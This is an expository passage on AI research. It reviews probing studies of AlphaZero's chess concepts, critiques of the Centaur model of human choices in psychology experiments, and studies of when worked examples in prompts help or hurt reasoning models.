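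People gave AlphaGo Zero some help, but no examples of human play. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built in: the rules, a way of scoring finished games, an input laid out as a grid like the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. People also designed the network and the search.

### Turning a chess concept into a number

DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The resulting program, AlphaZero, plays chess, shogi and Go better than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether its network represents the concepts people use to talk about chess.

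The researchers needed concepts that a computer could check, so they defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. The simplest concepts are yes-or-no questions. For example, a player scores 1 for "bishop pair" if they still have both bishops, and 0 otherwise.

King safety is harder to define because it depends on several things, such as whether pawns shelter the king and whether enemy pieces can get near it. McGrath and colleagues took their formula from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates a position by adding up scores for features chess players care about. One part of the program scores the safety of each king, and the concept's value is White's score minus Black's, adjusted for how far the game has progressed.

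McGrath and colleagues took similar formulas from Stockfish for mobility (how freely the pieces can move), threats, space and material (the value of the pieces each side has left). They wrote 116 more concepts themselves, mostly specific features such as forks and pins. Their "human concepts" are therefore programmers' versions of chess ideas. They acknowledge that another engine would score some positions differently and that no grandmaster judges a position exactly as Stockfish does.

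### Fitting the probes

AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 main stages, or layers, and each layer outputs 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 games from a database of human chess, computed every concept for the positions in them, and recorded the network's activity on the same positions. AlphaZero never trained on these games. The researchers used them only to examine copies of the network saved at different points in its million-step training.

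For each concept, layer and saved copy, they fitted a separate probe. The probe multiplies each of the 16,384 numbers by a weight of its own, adds up the results and adds a constant:

predicted concept = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are the network's activity and the w's are the probe's weights. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. Fitting minimizes the squared error on up to 100,000 positions plus a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer. A more flexible probe might itself compute king safety from the positions of the pieces, and we would then learn little about AlphaZero from its success.

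The researchers scored each probe on 30,000 positions held out from its training. For concepts with a range of values, they used r², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Suppose the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5, while always guessing 2 would give 2, so the probe scores 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

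The researchers used two controls. In the first, the probe read the raw description of the board instead of the network's activity. The board position already determines every concept, so the network can only make the concepts easier to read, and this comparison measures how much easier. In the second, the probe tried to predict random numbers attached to the positions, to check that it could not simply fit anything. The researchers also compared copies of the network saved during training. They fitted every probe in the same way on the same positions, so any difference between an early copy and a late one must come from what AlphaZero learned in between.

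### When the concepts became readable

Probes could read many of the concepts, including complex ones, more accurately from the trained network than from the raw board. A second training run gave very similar results. The table shows roughly when the changes happened and how AlphaZero opened its games at the time.

| Training steps | Concepts | Opening moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | AlphaZero learns roughly what material is worth | Almost evenly spread over all legal moves until about 25,000 |
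| 25,000–60,000 | Many concepts start to become readable at about 32,000 | Standard openings appear quickly |
| 64,000 | Stockfish's total score is readable from the tenth layer on, with r² above 0.75 | Gradual refinement |
| 128,000 | Readability of the total score levels off, and piece values are close to those in chess books | Gradual refinement |

The network's opening moves changed abruptly during training. For example, when White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares, Black has 20 possible replies. The untrained network assigned the four most familiar replies a combined probability of 20 per cent, the same as chance. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, that probability rose to 80 per cent.

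The figures for material and piece values come from another analysis, in which McGrath and colleagues used concepts to predict the network's forecast of who would win. Material became a useful predictor at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility became useful from about 32,000.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw any of these measurements. He thought the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material better, and that the version at 64,000 steps differed from the one at 32,000 mainly in king safety. His account broadly fits the order in which the concepts began to predict the network's forecasts. It also adds evidence from how AlphaZero played, since the probes measure only its internal activity.

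Probes couldn't read every concept. They did worst on concepts involving pawns, perhaps because there are so many pawns on the board and the penalty lets a probe use only a few of the network's numbers. Threats and some measures of material were easier to read in early layers than in later ones. AlphaZero may use this information in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or convert it into a form that a simple probe can't read.

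Some of the probes' mistakes were also informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score had its largest errors. In all 12 of these where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays exchanges out before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth and may stop in the middle of an exchange, so taking the capture into account would help its network evaluate the position.

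### What a probe cannot show

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe shows only a correlation, and that the network may represent something that tends to accompany the concept instead of the concept itself. For instance, if a network tracked how many enemy pieces stood near the king, a probe would probably predict king safety fairly well. Testing on new positions doesn't solve the problem if the number of nearby enemy pieces is correlated with king safety there too.

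No value of r² clearly separates concepts the network represents from those it doesn't, and a low score may only mean that the information is in a form the probe can't use.

A probe also does not show that the network uses the concept. The same problem arose with the carry in Dalton's experiments, and it applies to the analysis of AlphaZero's forecasts. King safety may help an outsider predict the forecast even if the network computes it some other way.

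Changing the concept would help to settle this, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is pinned, moving it exposes its own king to check. An experimenter who moves the queen out of reach of capture therefore also puts the king in check, and AlphaZero's play could change in response to either. Changing the network's internal activity directly avoids this problem, but it may create a pattern that never occurs in normal play, which would make the results meaningless.

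Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, changed AlphaZero's internal activity directly. They used puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions for each, and found a direction in the network's activity that corresponded to each theme. When they pushed the activity slightly in that direction, the network chose correct solutions more often. The improvement was greatest for the directions that had best identified their theme in an earlier test. This is evidence that the directions can influence AlphaZero's choice of move. To find out whether AlphaZero relies on them in normal play, researchers would also have to remove them and see whether it played worse.

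All of this concerns only the network, not the search. AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 when it chose moves without searching, slightly below the rating of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui. A probe of the network can therefore miss much of what makes the whole program strong.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, so they had to start from AlphaZero's choices rather than a list of known concepts.

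When AlphaZero searches, it compares many possible continuations and chooses one. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the choice. They looked for a set of weights, much like a probe's, that scored the chosen continuation at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, or no higher than them if the plan was to avoid something. Among the sets that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which favours simple concepts.

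This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. The researchers narrowed them down as follows:

1. They used only positions where AlphaZero disagreed about the best move with a slightly weaker version of itself, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late.
2. They checked whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
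3. They compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, using the network's activity on 17,184 positions from each. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity on AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both the second and third steps. The test for whether a candidate is absent from human games uses only a sample of those games, as AlphaZero's own network represents them, so an idea that grandmasters know but seldom get to play could be mistaken for a new one.

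In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached in one move. Players have long known this trick, but its purpose here surprised the researchers. It creates a weakness near Black's king that makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later.

The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world championship titles or been among the world's strongest players. Each player first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, four per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts without help. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

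Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, give the results without saying which player is which:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average rise was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error (a measure of how far chance might shift the average) of 0.12. That looks too small, because no set of whole-number changes with eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles has a standard error below about 0.32. With an error of that size, the rise would still be hard to explain by chance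 alone, but the result is much less certain than it would be with an error of 0.12.

A bigger weakness is that the study describes no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, but four puzzles per concept are too few to even out differences in difficulty. The players may also have learned something more general, that the answer would probably look wrong to a person. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players of this standard look for unusual moves anyway.

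Schut and colleagues could have made a better comparison by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. If these players had improved less, that would have been good evidence that the first group had learned the concepts. The researchers made a similar comparison when they taught the student networks, by also training students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less. The study as run shows only that the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often after seeing its solutions.

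The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played something else, which counted as wrong.

### Human concepts without human teachers

AlphaZero's network contains information about king safety, threats and piece values, and none of it came from human games. The journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* adds that nothing in the training rewarded human-like play or human-like internal activity. The simplest explanation is that these concepts are useful for winning at chess. A player who loses the king loses the game, and a queen can do more than a pawn, so anyone who plays well has reason to keep track of king safety and piece values.

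AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero learned concepts only partly in the order that people do. A machine need not follow that order if the shared concepts come from the game. AlphaZero learned about material first, as beginners do, but AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late. Ladders are long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn in Go. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard corner sequences from professional play, but later preferred previously unknown variations.

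Humans and AlphaZero differ even more in how their chess openings developed. In the 135 recorded games from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always moved the king's pawn first, and players tried more alternatives over the following centuries. AlphaZero instead started with all 20 first moves equally likely and dropped most of them. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, which can be converted into a number of equally likely moves. Human variety grew from about 1.3 moves to 3.7 by the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero's shrank from 20 to between 7 and 8. The final figures aren't directly comparable, because AlphaZero's training adds some random moves.

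If a probe found the concept of king safety in a chess network trained on grandmasters' games, that alone would not be evidence of human influence. The network may have learned the concept from those games, but AlphaZero acquired something similar without them. Human habits that the game doesn't require would be better evidence.

In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black has two main replies, and McGrath and colleagues see no major difference in quality between them. People long preferred one, a quiet pawn move, and considered the other, a knight move called the Berlin defence, slightly worse, until Kramnik made it popular at the top level. AlphaZero came to prefer the pawn move in two training runs and the Berlin defence in two others. A network trained on older human games might choose the pawn move because people did, but a single network's choice would prove very little because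 the preference varies from run to run. Researchers would need to compare several networks trained with the human games and several trained without them.

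## Centaur: a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments

Many of the habits that psychologists study, such as sticking to a rule after it has stopped working, don't help with the task, unlike the chess concepts that AlphaZero found for itself. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict what people chose in 160 experiments. Given this training, there is little doubt that Centaur learned something from people. The dispute is over whether it absorbed the way people solve these tasks or only regularities in their choices.

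### Writing experiments as text

Binz and colleagues assembled a dataset called Psych-101, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in experiments on memory, learning, planning and decision-making. They used experiments that had public records of every trial and that they could describe in words without losing much information, and they wrote out each experiment by hand. Each document covers one participant's whole session. In a "bandit" experiment, for example, the participant repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The document contains the instructions, followed by the machine chosen and its payout on each trial. Special markers enclose each choice.

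The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a freely available language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and added a small number of new ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W, the adapted layer computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Training changes only L₁ and L₂, and α scales their contribution to the layer's output. If a layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W contains about 67 million weights. L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers and L₂ expands these back to 8,192, so L₁ and L₂ together contain only about 131,000 weights. Across the whole model, the new weights came to 0.15 per cent of Llama's total, or roughly 105 million.

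Centaur was trained with the logarithmic loss, like most imitation learners, but the loss was computed only on the tokens that recorded a human choice. Training was limited to one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting. This is behaviour cloning with tens of thousands of demonstrators, who often disagree, so the best the model can do is give each option the probability that people choose it.

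### New participants and new experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on data from the rest. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with 14 existing cognitive and statistical models, each designed for a particular kind of task.

The Rescorla–Wagner model is a typical cognitive model for bandit experiments. It keeps an estimated value for each machine and moves that estimate part of the way towards each reward the machine gives. With a learning rate of 0.5, a machine valued at 0.5 rises to 0.75 after a reward of 1. A second formula turns the values into choice probabilities. With a typical setting, the model would then choose this machine over one valued at 0.5 about 65 per cent of the time.

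The table gives the average loss per choice, where lower is better. "Cognitive model" means the specialised model for the task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 64 per cent for the person's actual choice, and a loss of 0.56 to about 57 per cent. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment.

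The new cover story changed a task about spaceships searching planets for treasure into one about magic carpets. The new structure was a bandit experiment with three options, whereas the bandits in Psych-101 have either two options or more than three. The logical reasoning questions came from a study based on the American law school admission test. Centaur also did well on six other experiments unlike those in its training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

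The comparison with Llama is more informative, because the two models differ only in the training on Psych-101. The cognitive models were at a disadvantage because each used one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to each participant by reading their earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately. In the three-option experiment, the cognitive model also used parameters from a two-option task, and it scored 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 from giving all three options equal probability.

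Centaur's improvement over Llama in logical reasoning also doesn't by itself show that it could predict how people reason. Questions in the law school test have five options, and giving each the same probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. This comparison isn't conclusive, because Centaur's average may include other kinds of answer with more possibilities, such as people's estimates of their own scores.

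### How much the earlier choices reveal

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in a participant's choices that can be predicted without information about the task. For example, if a participant repeats the previous choice on 90 per cent of trials, a rule that always gives "repeat" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, against 0.69 for a coin toss. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when the prompt contained no psychological task, but it did poorly on some other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices.

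In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had best predicted people's choices. In one version they deleted the instructions but kept the record of the session. In another they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", whatever else the prompt contained. In another they deleted everything except the participant's choices.

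| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| Session record without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Session record with the order to answer "J" | 4 of 4 |
| Choices only | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compares the model to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers.

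The choices-only result is the most damaging, because on two tasks Centaur did better with only a string of choices than the cognitive models did with the details of the task. Its lead over those models is therefore poor evidence that it represents the tasks as people do. The choices-only result also makes the magic-carpet result weaker evidence, since a habit such as repeating choices doesn't depend on the cover story. However, Centaur predicted people significantly less well under all three alterations than with the original prompts, so it makes some use of the rest of the text.

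The order to answer "J" is harder to interpret. Liu and Ding reason that a model that follows instructions would obey it. But Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, and the participants in the record had pressed other keys. A person predicting the next choice from that record would probably ignore the order too. Deleting the instructions is a similarly weak test, because a reader can often work out the task from a long record of choices and results.

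Neither paper reports giving people the altered prompts, so we don't know how much their predictions would have changed. A better test would use instructions that change what participants do. For example, researchers could ask a new group to collect as few points as possible and see whether Centaur's predictions changed as the group's choices did. The first few choices would matter most, because Centaur would have little history to rely on.

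### Changing a word that changes the meaning

For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected new human ratings. They took 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour from earlier studies and changed a few letters or words in each to alter its meaning. For example, they changed "shame" to "shave" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave the models the same instructions along with some example ratings.

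| | People | Centaur | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, original items | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with people, reworded items | – | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Average change in rating after rewording | 2.20 | 1.25 | 1.18 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48. Centaur's ratings changed too, but on average by little more than half as much as people's, and often for different items. One statistical test showed no significant difference between Centaur and people after correction for multiple comparisons. Another, which checked whether a single line could describe how both sets of ratings changed, showed a clear difference.

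This is good evidence that Centaur can fail to match human judgements when an item's meaning changes but its wording stays familiar. Centaur and Llama scored nearly the same, so training on Psych-101 made almost no difference here. The near-perfect agreement on the original items must therefore have come from Llama, whose training text may have included those scenarios or similar ones. Psych-101 consists largely of learning and decision-making tasks, so the result is weaker evidence of how Centaur would respond to new wording in those.

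### Letting Centaur make its own choices

In all the prediction tests that include a history, Centaur's input includes what a real person did on every earlier trial. The model is therefore tested only in situations that resulted from people's choices, like a driving network tested on recordings. Researchers can instead let Centaur make each choice and give it the result before the next trial.

Namazova and colleagues explain why the two tests can disagree. Suppose one slot machine pays more often for the first 50 trials and the other pays more often after that, and a participant switches machines once, on trial 56. A rule that always predicts the participant will repeat their last choice will be wrong only once in 99 predictions. But if the same rule is used to play the game, it will never switch machines.

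They ran this experiment with payout chances of 80 and 20 per cent that swapped halfway through. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the recorded choices, but these came from a Rescorla–Wagner model rather than from people, so the scores don't show how well either model predicts human choices. When the models made their own choices, Centaur adapted to the swap less well than Llama did, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. That failure to switch is still revealing, since people normally change machines within several trials.

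The evidence conflicts on the horizon task, a bandit experiment in which participants have either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, against 52.78 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's behavior did not differ between one choice and six in the way people's does, and that its good choices did not increase over the six trials as much as people's did.

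The papers used different measures, and a player can earn a normal total with an unusual pattern of choices. Binz and colleagues also counted totals as equivalent if they were within three points of each other, which is about one standard deviation of the human scores. Scoring the same runs by both papers' measures would help resolve the disagreement.

Two other results from Binz and colleagues are evidence that Centaur can reproduce some human patterns, including a human weakness. On a planning task, its runs varied in much the same way as people's, with some relying on a model of the task, some on past rewards alone and some on a mixture. In a game that required predicting other players, Centaur predicted human players correctly 64 per cent of the time, but an artificial player with matched statistics only 35 per cent of the time. People in the original study also had difficulty predicting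 the artificial player.

Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and the rule changes periodically. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A specialised model did better, but it had been trained on other people's results from the same test. Centaur is thus an unreliable substitute for human participants, particularly in new experiments, where researchers would have most use for it.

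### Comparing Centaur with brain recordings

Matching choices leaves open whether Centaur's internal activity resembles anything in the brain. Binz and colleagues used brain scans from an earlier study, in which 94 people each made 300 choices in versions of the two-step task that were not in Psych-101. The scanner measured changes in blood flow, an indirect sign of brain activity. The comparison worked as follows:

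1. The researchers gave Centaur the text of each participant's session and recorded its internal activity before each choice and after each result.
2. They compressed this activity to the combinations of numbers that accounted for 95 per cent of its variation.
3. For each participant and each brain region, they fitted a weighted sum of these numbers that predicted the region's activity in two blocks of the experiment.
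4. They used the weighted sum to predict activity in a third block and calculated the correlation between prediction and measurement.

The method resembles the probes used on AlphaZero, except that it predicts brain activity instead of a chess concept. The main baseline was Llama, tested in the same way. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer tested, and a conventional cognitive model did much worse than either.

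In a second comparison, five people read 1,000 short sentences in a scanner. The correlation with their brain activity was on average only 0.007 higher for Centaur than for Llama, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013, and the difference was not significant in any single layer. Binz and colleagues ran this test mainly to check that fine-tuning had not damaged Llama's existing match with the brain.

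Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that the method detects only that both the brain and Centaur keep track of the task. Activity in a brain region involved in pressing a button will be easier to predict from a model that better predicts which button the person presses. Centaur could therefore improve on Llama here just because it predicts choices better, even if it doesn't process the task as a brain does. The cognitive model's low score is also weak evidence, because that model supplies far fewer numbers for the weighted sum.

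A stricter baseline would include the probability each model assigned to the next choice and how unlikely the result was according to that model. If Centaur's other internal activity still improved predictions of brain activity, that would be better evidence of a shared representation. Even then, as with the chess probes, the researchers would need to change that internal activity to find out whether Centaur uses it.

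### Prediction and explanation

Some critics think the larger problem is that Centaur might teach researchers little about the mind even if all its predictions were correct. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can predict behavior without explaining it, and that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition. O'Grady (2025) reported their tests of its memory and reaction times in a news story for *Science*. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, which appears to reprint her story, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and researchers could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond.

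The digit test is strong evidence that Centaur doesn't use a human procedure for short-term memory. A person has to hold the digits in mind, while Centaur's network can look back at the text. The reaction times are weaker evidence because, as Orr and colleagues note, a time in Centaur's output is a predicted token, not a measure of how long any process took. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took over it better than Llama's did, but this too is only a match with behaviour.

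Orr and colleagues argue that a theory of cognition has to rule some things out. They cite Soar and ACT-R, two long-standing computer models that specify mechanisms for memory and decision-making. Under either model, people could not remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict such results if someone trained it on them, so its success with real data doesn't explain why people forget. Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data, but that figure counts all of Llama's weights. The fine-tuning trained only about ten per choice, although this doesn't affect their main argument.

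*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. The objection is sound for most of the evidence so far, since tests by Liu and Ding show that Centaur can predict many choices without the information a participant would need.

Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to these critiques. When the *Nature* paper came out, Binz told Whalen, in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*, that other researchers needed to validate the model. The paper describes turning Centaur into a theory as the next step and gives an example of how a predictive model might help.

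In the example, people chose between two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. It suggested that participants chose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula, which scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

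They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the formula did, in which people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A new formula that combined the two considerations, instead of using one only to break ties, scored 71.7. It is a specific hypothesis about how people make this decision, which researchers can test in new experiments. Centaur helped them find it by showing which choices the old formula had missed, which it could do without following the procedure itself.

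## Worked examples in the prompt: where they stopped helping and where they still do

Unlike Centaur's training, a worked example in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers can therefore test the example's effect by running the same model just twice, once with it and once without. They call a prompt with a few examples "few-shot" and one with none "zero-shot".

Few-shot prompting became popular after 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 handled many tasks after seeing a handful of examples. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google added written steps to the examples, which they called chain-of-thought prompting. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM model solved about 57 per cent of the school word problems in the GSM8K test, compared with about 18 per cent when the examples gave only answers. But there were early signs that examples taught less than they seemed to. *Large Language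 Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) describes giving a model worked examples of common-sense questions before testing it on arithmetic. The examples helped considerably when both kinds of question were multiple-choice, and much less when the answer formats differed. In both cases the model did better when it was given no examples and asked to reason step by step.

### When the examples stopped helping

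In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning model", which writes out long working before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", and they advise users to just describe the problem. They give no figures for this.

R1 may have absorbed what worked examples teach, but if so, not all of it came from worked solutions written for that purpose. An earlier version, R1-Zero, went straight from training on general text to reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. However, the general text contained a great deal of mathematics, so R1-Zero had already been trained on plenty of human working.

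*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that a scoring fault had exaggerated the value of examples for ordinary chat models. Popular testing software took the last number in a reply to a GSM8K problem as the model's answer. But models without examples often boxed their answers, as the prompt asked, and sometimes wrote more afterward. A reply that boxed the correct answer, 18 dollars, and then added "for all 3 days" would be scored as a wrong answer of 3. Examples reduced this problem by showing the model how to end its reply.

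When Cheng and colleagues made the scoring software read the number in the box, the scores without examples rose above all the scores with examples. The comparison was uneven because they had corrected only the scores without examples, but their later experiments used the corrected scoring throughout.

Cheng and colleagues also blanked out parts of the examples under the old scoring. Scores fell as they replaced the questions with "xxx", then the solutions as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Examples with only the closing phrase left still helped, but fully blanked examples were no better than none. They conclude that the examples mainly taught the answer format. The blanking test alone can't establish this, because removing the solutions also lowered the scores, and the solutions might have taught some reasoning.

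The experiments with corrected scoring are better evidence. The researchers tried several ways of choosing eight examples for each problem. For most recent models, the examples made no difference or lowered the score, and the few improvements were tiny. Examples clearly helped a Llama 3.2 model with only one billion weights and two models from 2023, Llama 2 and Qwen, with seven billion each. Examples written by R1 or a stronger chat model worked better than the traditional ones, but seldom better than no examples.

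Cheng and colleagues replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX". In most settings this made little difference, and the largest model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights, sometimes did slightly better. These models seem to have made little use of the examples. Even the prompts without examples gave them some help, because every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step.

### Copying the wrong part of an example

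Ignoring the examples can't explain the decline that DeepSeek reported, because a model that ignored them would score the same with and without them. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked for another explanation by testing five reasoning models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For each question, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put these in the prompt with R1's full working. Two of the models had been trained on R1's solutions, so the working in the prompt resembled their training data.

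Every model did worse with examples on both tests, and adding more examples lowered accuracy further. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 per cent, and three lowered it by up to 35 per cent. On GPQA, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8 per cent. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) also reports that some correct examples reduce accuracy.

Wang, Liang and colleagues blame two kinds of mistake. The model may treat a similar question as identical and copy its steps, or it may fail to extract the useful strategy and adapt it. In one problem, people choose seats from a row of 16 chairs, and nobody may have a neighbour on both sides. The example in the prompt ruled out any two adjacent choices, and the model applied this rule to the chairs. That rule forbids choosing chairs 1, 2 and 4, which the problem allows. The model should have taken the method of listing the forbidden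 patterns from the example.

The other illustration is less convincing. The question concerns arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The example split the same digits into two groups that each added up to about 18, and the model, apparently copying this step, concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. That conclusion is correct, although the paper treats it as a misapplied shortcut. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. All eight digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, either 0 or 22. A difference of 22 is impossible because one sum would have to be 7, and four different digits from 1 to 8 add up to at least 10. The model did overlook that the last digit must be even.

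The researchers then removed the example after the model had written its working but before it gave its answer. Accuracy was higher than with the example present throughout but lower than with no example, so the example had harmed both the working and the final answer.

### Making the examples useful again

To help the models learn from an example without copying it, the researchers split the job into steps, a method they call Insight-to-Solve (I2S):

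1. The model compares the example's question with the new question and lists what is similar and what is different.
2. It reads the example's working, with this comparison in front of it, and writes down which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the new question using these notes, without seeing the example's working.

A longer version, I2S+, adds rounds in which the model criticises and revises its own working. In *Beyond Examples*, Wu, Feng and colleagues also replace specific examples with more general patterns of reasoning.

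The table gives the percentage of AIME 2025 questions each model answered correctly. The last column shows results without examples, using each model's most common answer from 32 attempts at each question.

| Model | No examples | I2S | I2S+ | Vote of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

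All three models did better with I2S than with no examples, but the vote, which used no examples, did slightly better than I2S+. On GPQA, I2S+ beat the vote for two of the three models, by at most 2.7 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation. The main experiments also lack an obvious control, running the same steps with an unrelated example. If that raised scores as much, the example's content would not explain the gain. AIME has only 30 questions, so a ten-point gain means three more correct answers.

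The attempt still affects how to read the earlier results. An example may fail to help because the model already knows what it teaches, or because the model can't use it. Comparing scores with and without the example doesn't show which, a general problem that *Beyond Gain* treats formally. If a model does better once someone restates the lesson in a usable form, it still had something to learn from the example. Wang, Liang and colleagues make this plausible for their models, but establishing it would require the unrelated-example control.

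### A study that found the opposite

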